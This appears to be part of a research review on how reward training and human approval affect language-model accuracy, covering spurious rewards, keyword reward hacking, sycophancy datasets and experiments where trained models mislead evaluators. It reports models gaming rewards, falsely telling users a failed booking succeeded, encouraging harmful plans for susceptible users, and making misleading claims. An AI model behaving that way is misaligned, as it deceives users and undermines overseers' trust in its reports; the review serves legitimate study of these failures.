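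The covariance is positive, and the trait becomes more common, exactly when the model's original answers with the trait have larger weights on average than those without it. This can happen even if nobody meant to reward the trait and the trait didn't cause the high reward.

The condition is simpler when the pressure is weak. The weight is then approximately 1 + β × reward, and for a trait present in a share s of the answers,

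change ≈ β × s(1 − s) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Under weak pressure, a trait grows if answers that have it receive a higher reward on average than answers that don't. This is the mean-gap condition. When the trait is correctness and the reward is approval, the gap is J, so the formula gives the same result as before. Because of the factor s(1 − s), training barely changes a trait that is nearly always present or nearly always absent. A reward that slightly favours giving in to a user's false belief should therefore have little effect on a model that almost never gives in.

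Strong pressure can reverse the result, because rare answers with very high rewards start to dominate. Suppose every answer that corrects the user gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 10% get 5. Correction has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, so weak pressure favours it. But at β = 1, a correcting answer has a weight of e, or about 2.7, while agreeing answers have an average weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e^5, or about 15.7. Agreement therefore becomes more common, mostly because of the few agreeing answers that get a reward of 5.

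Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average. They then had a model write several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

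The reward models preferred the correction on most prompts, so they had learned something about truth, but they preferred agreement with the user's mistake on the other 30% to 40%. The exact share is uncertain because the model wrote these 128 answers under instructions to agree or to correct, and its answers without those instructions may differ.

A reward model learns from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, the model scores agreeing answers higher on average when the mean of ln(P / (1 − P)) across comparisons is above zero. The formula gives extra weight to lopsided votes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but the mean is about −0.09, so correcting answers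 score higher on average. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit every vote.

### Four kinds of answer

A small example shows how praise for confidence affects accuracy. Suppose every answer is either confident or hedged, and either right or wrong. Confident answers earn a reward of 1, hedged answers earn 0, and the optimisation pressure is set so that e^β = 4. Training then multiplies the probability of each confident answer by 4 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 100%.

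If 30% of the model's answers start out confident and right, 20% confident and wrong, 30% hedged and right, and 20% hedged and wrong, the multiplication gives 120, 80, 30 and 20. Dividing each by their total of 250 gives 48%, 32%, 12% and 8%. The table shows this case and two others that also start at 60% accuracy.

| Kind of answer | Confidence unrelated to accuracy | Confident answers less accurate | Confident answers more accurate |
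|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 30% → 48% | 20% → 32% | 40% → 64% |
| Confident, wrong | 20% → 32% | 30% → 48% | 10% → 16% |
| Hedged, right | 30% → 12% | 40% → 16% | 20% → 8% |
| Hedged, wrong | 20% → 8% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 12% |
| All right answers | 60% → 60% | 60% → 48% | 60% → 72% |
| J before training | 0 | −0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first case, accuracy stays at 60%, so an ordinary test would show no damage. But confident errors rise from 20% of all answers before training to 32% afterwards. The share of errors that come with a hedge, which might have made the user check, falls from half to a fifth. If the heat-pump report had come from the trained model, its false growth figure would have been more likely to appear without a warning.

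In the second case, accuracy falls to 48%, because the model was most confident where it was most often wrong. That could happen with popular misconceptions, which are stated confidently many times in a model's training data.

The third case shows that praise for confidence can also help, but only up to a limit. With more pressure, almost every answer becomes confident, and accuracy approaches 80%, the share of confident answers that were right at the start. If the user's mistakes had been random with the same J of 0.42, stronger pressure would have moved accuracy towards 100%. When mistakes are systematic, J also changes during training. In this case, it has fallen to 0.32 by the end of the training in the table, and it approaches zero as hedged answers disappear and every answer earns the same praise.

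Random praise has a different effect from praise for confidence, even in the first case, where both have a J of zero. A user who praises 80% of everything at random gives every kind of answer an expected reward of 0.8. Training on that expected reward multiplies every probability by the same number (4^0.8, or about 3). The rescaling cancels this, so the probabilities stay the same.

Training uses a limited number of random rewards, so they never balance exactly. In one group of answers, several wrong ones may be rewarded by chance, and the next update makes them slightly more likely. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes more or less common by luck. In their model, the updates have no preferred direction, but a single training run can still end up some distance from where it began.

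### Random rewards that raised test scores

Random rewards have sometimes improved a model's accuracy substantially. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards seemed to produce almost three-quarters of that gain.

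According to a summary of the research by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, the model also gained 24.6 points when the program rewarded answers that matched an incorrect solution. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that a model learns errors when J is below zero.

Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. Rad and colleagues' own run on code with random rewards gained only 0.6 points. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the large gains.

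*The training method favours existing habits.* GRPO limits, or "clips", how far a single update can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can move between 40% and 60%. A word at 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which is impossible to reach, so only its lower limit of 68% can take effect. Because clipping limits decreases but not increases for words that are already likely, those words tend to become more likely, even if the rewards are random.

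*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this bias. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code that is never run, and it tends to do better on MATH-500 when it does. Lambert, a co-author of the study, reports in the Interconnects blog post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to over 90%. On this account, the training method, not the reward, strengthened the habit of writing code, and accuracy rose because that habit happened to help.

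*The model had already seen the test.* In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither reproduced any problems from a newer test. Training might therefore have helped Qwen recall memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieval.

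Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any training data. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The J rule predicts these results. But long chains of random arithmetic differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so the results don't prove that memory caused the whole gain on MATH-500.

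*Random rewards do less harm to more accurate models.* *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family. Rad and colleagues' analysis also implies that clipping has little effect when the training steps are small. Chen and colleagues instead point to the model's starting ability. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce them less often.

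The size of the gains is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with the standard chat format than with the bare problem. Much of the apparent improvement from training brought the model back to the level it could already reach without the format. Chandak and colleagues similarly object that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

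A model can be better at a task than its accuracy at default settings suggests. Language models normally choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Egashira and colleagues report that lowering it from 1 to 0.6 raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on arithmetic from 20.6% to 53.3% without any training. Any training that makes a model's choices less random could produce a similar jump, whatever it rewards.

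### What random rewards can draw out

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tried to separate these explanations. They used published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are versions of the model saved at many points in its training. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards. Because the problems were new, leaked test questions can't explain gains on them.

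How much the model improved depended heavily on the checkpoint. An early one barely improved with either kind of reward. The checkpoint at the end of the first main stage of training started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Shortly afterwards, the developers switched to higher-quality and task-focused text. A checkpoint from just after the switch started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

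The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether starting accuracy could explain the difference. They saved answers from the checkpoints just before and just after the switch, gave each answer a fixed random reward, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

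| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' account can explain why better answers helped, but not why two models learned different amounts from identical answers and rewards. The later checkpoint seems to have had some ability that it wasn't yet using reliably.

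Another test replaced the text of every question with meaningless fragments. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, none of the 32 runs ever exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned any arithmetic from the fragments, so the instruction must have helped bring out a way of working it already had.

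The random rewards gave the model no information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining training with a different answer key. Since the rewards depend only on chance, every step of the training would be the same. Any gain under random rewards must therefore come from the model, the prompts and the training method.

The best runs are impressive, but a developer would need an answer key to identify them. With only random praise, the developer would have to pick a run blindly and should expect the average result, which was small or negative at most checkpoints. Mao and colleagues also don't establish what the gains consist of. The model may be combining skills it had learned separately, or it may just have found a more reliable way to write out its answers.

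These explanations can all be partly true. Clipping could strengthen a habit, that habit could be recalling a leaked solution or using a sound method of calculation, and a capable model could have more good habits to strengthen. None of these explanations involves the model learning from the reward which answers are right.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors in a checker mostly slow learning down, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stop or undo it. Egashira and colleagues ran the clearest comparison, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They rewarded every right answer and some wrong ones, which they chose at random in one run. In other runs, they rewarded any wrong answer that was close to the right number or contained a certain word.

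| Wrong answers that also earned the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%. Rewarding half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only about three points. Rewarding the opener "Certainly" lowered it by more than 20 points, even though the word doesn't make a sum wrong.

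This happens because the group average is subtracted from each reward. Once the model opens every answer with "Certainly", every answer earns a reward of 1, so the average is also 1 and the difference is zero for right and wrong answers alike. J has fallen to zero, and the model stops learning to add. It has learned some arithmetic by then, so its accuracy levels off instead of collapsing. The same thing happens in the four-answer example, where the model learns nothing more from praise for confidence once every answer is confident.

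Rewarding "python" did far more damage because the models began to write code they couldn't run, followed by an invented result, and these answers were nearly always wrong. The effect of rewarding a feature depends on whether answers with that feature were more or less accurate than average at the start, which is another form of the covariance in Shapira and colleagues' theorem. It also depends on how common the feature was. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty reward had nothing to reinforce and did no harm.

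Egashira and colleagues checked this with dozens of three-word phrases. Rewarding "to the result", which was common and tended to appear in good answers, made accuracy level off at 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which was about as common but tended to appear in bad answers, made the model repeat its instructions, and its accuracy was 2%. The phrase "let me verify" was rarer and also tended to appear in bad answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

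Models are less likely to exploit a feature that earns the reward only some of the time. When "python" earned it in half of the cases instead of all, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a clean reward. A right answer still earned the reward every time, so calculating correctly earned more reward than writing "python". With human praise, a right answer isn't guaranteed to be rewarded.

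Some systematic errors are harmless because the model can't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines code tests that accidentally pass faulty programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet such programs didn't become more common during training. The tests were too lenient, but on average they still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones, and the model learned no simple trick for passing them.

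AI judges have proved easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The judge had learned what good answers usually look like, so the model learned to win its approval with an opening alone.

### From mathematics to human praise

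The algebra applies to any reward, including human approval. It is less clear whether the effects would be as large, partly because a reward model learns from many people. Their stray clicks mostly cancel out but their shared tastes don't, so random mistakes should matter less than in the experiments with corrupted rewards, and systematic mistakes should matter more.

In the medical experiment, acceptance was 8 percentage points higher for accurate AI answers than for less accurate ones, and about 10 points higher for AI answers than for the doctors', which people found harder to read. If writing style accounted for those 10 points, then by the mean-gap formula, weak training on this approval would change style slightly more than it changed accuracy, provided both traits were equally common at the start. The model would become a little more accurate and a little more readable, and a developer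 who saw approval rise couldn't tell which had contributed more.

The large gains from random rewards probably don't carry over to AI assistants, because they appeared mostly in models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. When Wu and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already had that training, the gains were marginal. Random praise might strengthen a skill that a model already has, such as setting out a calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a growth figure for the heat-pump market.

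A collapse like the one with "python" is also unlikely, because most users would notice an assistant that only repeated its instructions, and developers combine approval with other rewards. The "Certainly" result is a more plausible guide. A model could learn whatever most easily pleases people, and further praise would then teach it little about accuracy. But human tastes are more varied than a keyword, and nobody has shown that approval would level off as sharply.

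An experiment by Zhu and Kang, which Gupta and Joshi describe, is the closest parallel to a rater who shares the model's misconceptions. Zhu and Kang replaced some or all of the answer key with wrong answers that the model had given. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by an average of 1.5 points when a tenth of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Correcting for random errors didn't help, even with the true error rates.

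Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi left out most work on reward models learned from human preferences, so their conclusions about systematic errors are predictions about RLHF that still need to be tested with human approval as the reward.

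## What happens to accuracy when models are trained on human approval?

Training on human approval can make a model less accurate. The clearest damage has come when the people or simulated users giving approval couldn't tell whether an answer was true. In one shopping experiment, when a model's information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the model claimed the product had it 12% of the time before being trained to satisfy evaluators and 68% of the time afterward. Raters usually prefer the truth when they can recognise it, and rewarding models based on direct fact checks has raised accuracy.

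Many papers address this question, but the evidence is limited. A full test would collect approval from real people, train a model on it and measure accuracy. Most experiments replace at least one of these steps, for example by having a language model play the user. The best-known experiment in which people judged the results has also drawn serious criticism.

### Do raters choose agreement over truth?

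Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often gave in to users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted a correct answer. The researchers then looked for a cause in the data used to train such assistants.

The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered, using a reward model's formula but replacing the difference in scores with a weighted sum of the 23 comparisons. The formula predicted 71% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a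 large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. When a user is wrong, training on data like these encourages a model both to agree with the user and to be truthful, which conflict.

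The researchers also tested that conflict directly, with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and the possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time.

That figure is easy to misread because the comparison favored agreement. The bare correction told the user only that they were wrong, while each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually scored a correction higher than agreement when it came with an explanation. Even then, agreement scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably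 when the misconception was harder.

Preferring agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets, including Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more with the claim than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

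| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as users | Real users | Annotators in five countries |
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

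In the Anthropic data, raters favoured agreement much more when a user made a valid factual claim than when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in 2023 was therefore probably justified. But the two kinds of claim differ in subject as well as validity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of validity.

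The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying. When voters made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as blaming a friend for a quarrel they had started themselves, they favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. These voters were judging answers to their own messages, which fits Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy arises when the same person asks the question and judges the answer. Annotators in Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the claim was invalid.

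Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so the gaps show a possible cause of sycophancy, not its effect. Agreement with true claims could also do harm, because a reward model trained on raters' approval of it may learn that agreement itself earns approval, then give high scores to agreement with false claims. By Shapira and colleagues' theorem, even a small gap in reward can make a trait more common if training optimizes strongly enough for that reward.

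### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on human judgement and then asked people to find the models' errors. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem.

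For the reading task, one version of the experiment used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

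Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The students could also run the programs with their own tests.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
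|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. If half of the reading answers were right, J would equal 1 minus twice the share of mistaken judgements, so in the first row it would have fallen from 0.14 to −0.17. People would then have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

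The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers, while the original often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. In one case, the trained model made up statistics that convinced a reader its answer was right. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to follow but passed the simple tests people tried. One of its wrong programs passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

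Lower effort doesn't explain the students' extra mistakes. On average, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

But there are serious doubts about the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that "major bugs" may explain much of the result by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

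The original paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the two answer options as the input for the reading task, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model couldn't learn to find the right answer by reading, so writing more persuasive arguments was the easiest way to earn a higher reward.

Part of the result still holds despite the criticism. Real people judged these answers, and they accepted more of the wrong ones after the model was trained. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce errors that people find harder to catch, but it's poor evidence that ordinary RLHF will do so. The correction also covers only one setting, so it doesn't settle what happened in the other two.

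### What if a few users reward the wrong thing?

A reward model trained on paid raters' choices learns their average preferences. A company that trains on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has more information, because each conversation also contains clues about the user who gave the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model might learn from those clues.

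The researchers used language models to play the users and rate Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama to favour the kinds of answer that had received a thumbs-up, then used the updated model in the next round. An AI judge measured most of the harmful behaviour.

The test closest to ordinary accuracy involved booking a trip. The model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. With training, the model stopped mentioning it and often told users that the booking had succeeded. A user who gives a thumbs-up at that moment is rating how welcome the news is, because they won't learn that it's false until later.

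In other tests, simulated users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, or asked political questions that revealed their own views. The model learned to encourage the plans and agree with even extreme opinions. Larger Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained this way.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

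A small calculation shows how a minority of users can lead a model to learn harmful behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply earns 1 point from them but loses 1 point with anyone else, while a safe reply always earns 0. A model that treats everyone alike would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 with harmful replies, so training would discourage them. A model that can recognise the susceptible users does better by giving harmful replies only to them, for an average of 0.02. A developer watching average approval would hardly notice such a small gain.

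Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. The trained models often did about as well as the original, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users had scores indistinguishable from the original's. These tests don't include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but this barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove conversations with harmful replies worked better in some settings. In the booking test, it stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

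The main limitation is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results show what a model can learn from such users, but not how many real people behave like them. Later evidence, including the thumbs-up ratings of Claude described earlier and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, suggests that some do.

Information about the user can also raise agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that called for some disagreement. Undeserved agreement rose in every model, by an average of seven points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Assistants that remember their users therefore already have the kind of information that made targeting possible in the simulated conversations.

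### Does the model lose track of the truth?

A model that makes more false claims after training may represent the facts less accurately, or it may still represent them correctly but say something else. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these possibilities. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for the truth.

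Their main experiment took place in a simulated shop. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had information about the products. For the cheapest one, the researchers varied whether that information showed the feature was present, showed it was absent, or didn't mention it. The models came from the team's earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), which had trained them to raise evaluators' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B made each kind of claim before and after that training.

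| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was uncertain | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The three situations were equally common, so the share of claims that matched the assistant's information fell from about 71% to 44%. The training improved accuracy only when the good news was true. Over the same period, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%.

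To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and the claim the model made to the customer. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the probabilities perfectly, and 1 means that they are unrelated. (A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.) The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model could still often identify the facts when asked separately, but its sales talk depended on them much less.

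The most harmful change was in statements that are literally true but misleading, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. These became far more common in the shop, and each one harmed the customer's decision nearly twice as much as before. Checking whether each sentence is true wouldn't catch them.

The size of these effects depends partly on the setting. The researchers chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it had the right feature, which gave the assistant the strongest incentive to say so. On a wider set of 2,400 requests to different kinds of assistant, the same training raised each of four kinds of misleading language by only 8 to 10 percentage points. An AI model labelled these responses. Its labels often matched the majority view of human judges, but the judges agreed only weakly with one another about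 what counted as misleading.

The models were also small, and the training maximised satisfaction without a separate reward for accuracy. Current assistants are trained with several rewards, so their claims are unlikely to become this detached from the facts. The experiment is most relevant to an assistant that a shop trains on the ratings customers give right after a sale, before they have used the product.

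### Can a friendly tone cause errors by itself?

The experiments above gave higher rewards to answers that people liked, which could include false ones. People also like warmth, and rewarding it might make a model less accurate even if nobody rewards errors. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether training a model to use a warmer style is enough to reduce its accuracy.

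Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training used no ratings or rewards, so it isolates the effect of a warmer tone, which is one thing that approval might encourage.

The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, in models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. (The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than these averages.)

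The difference grew when users needed correcting. If a message included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. If the user also expressed an emotion, the difference was 12.1 points. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed. In another, from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a warm model treated the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an interesting idea instead of rejecting it.

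The warm models' accuracy disadvantage grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. This suggests that a user's distress is a bigger risk to accuracy than a compliment. The smaller gap doesn't mean that admiration made the warm models more accurate, since the original models may have got worse.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Compared with the originals, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the extra errors. All but the smallest of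 the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the errors weren't simply due to lost knowledge.

The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but errors still rose by an average of 7.0 points after adjustment for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

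However, the warm and cold rewrites may differ in ways other than warmth. The warm ones included validating language, which is close to agreement. The rewrites also contained few examples of kind disagreement, because most of the original conversations weren't about correcting someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on such examples, but they leave open whether this would keep a model both warm and accurate. The experiment also doesn't show that training on human approval would make a model this warm.

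### Weak and null results

Training a model to agree with errors doesn't necessarily ruin its judgement. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident language. No people gave feedback. Sahoo then tested calibration on 1,000 ordinary exam questions, using the expected calibration error:

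ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|.

Each group contains answers with similar confidence. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, that group has a gap of 0.1. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
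| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

Miscalibration was 0.006, or about half a percentage point, higher than in the original. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.38), and the same is true of the difference from the model trained on trivia (p = 0.41). The title describes a collapse that did not appear in the results. When Sahoo applied a standard statistical correction to the models' confidence, the ECE of the model trained to agree fell to 0.042, better than the original's corrected 0.060.

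The result also doesn't show that this kind of reward is safe. Training was short, and before it began the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled replies, so the reward may have had little effect. The exam questions contained no planted answers, so a model could remain well calibrated on them and still agree whenever a user suggests something false, much as the warm models did well on standard tests.

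Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small but consistent effect when an AI judge supplied the approval. They chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Some instructions went well beyond kindness, such as those for social harmony, which told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

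They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on each set of instructions. Undeserved agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Emphasising the value produced more undeserved agreement for all 20 values, so the difference probably isn't chance, but three points is a modest effect given that the researchers had selected these values to produce one. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Rewarding an appealing trait therefore doesn't necessarily make a model sycophantic. That depends on whether the judge treats disagreement as a failure to show the trait.

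### What separates harmful training from helpful training?

The most important difference is what the raters can know when they approve. The customers in the shop and the travellers in the booking test couldn't see the fact that mattered, so the most pleasing claim got the most approval whether or not it was true. The manager with the heat-pump report is in nearly the same position, although they could look up the growth figure if they thought to. By contrast, the crowdworkers in Sharma, Tong and colleagues' study had no hidden facts to discover when the misconceptions were easy, and they reliably preferred a well-explained correction.

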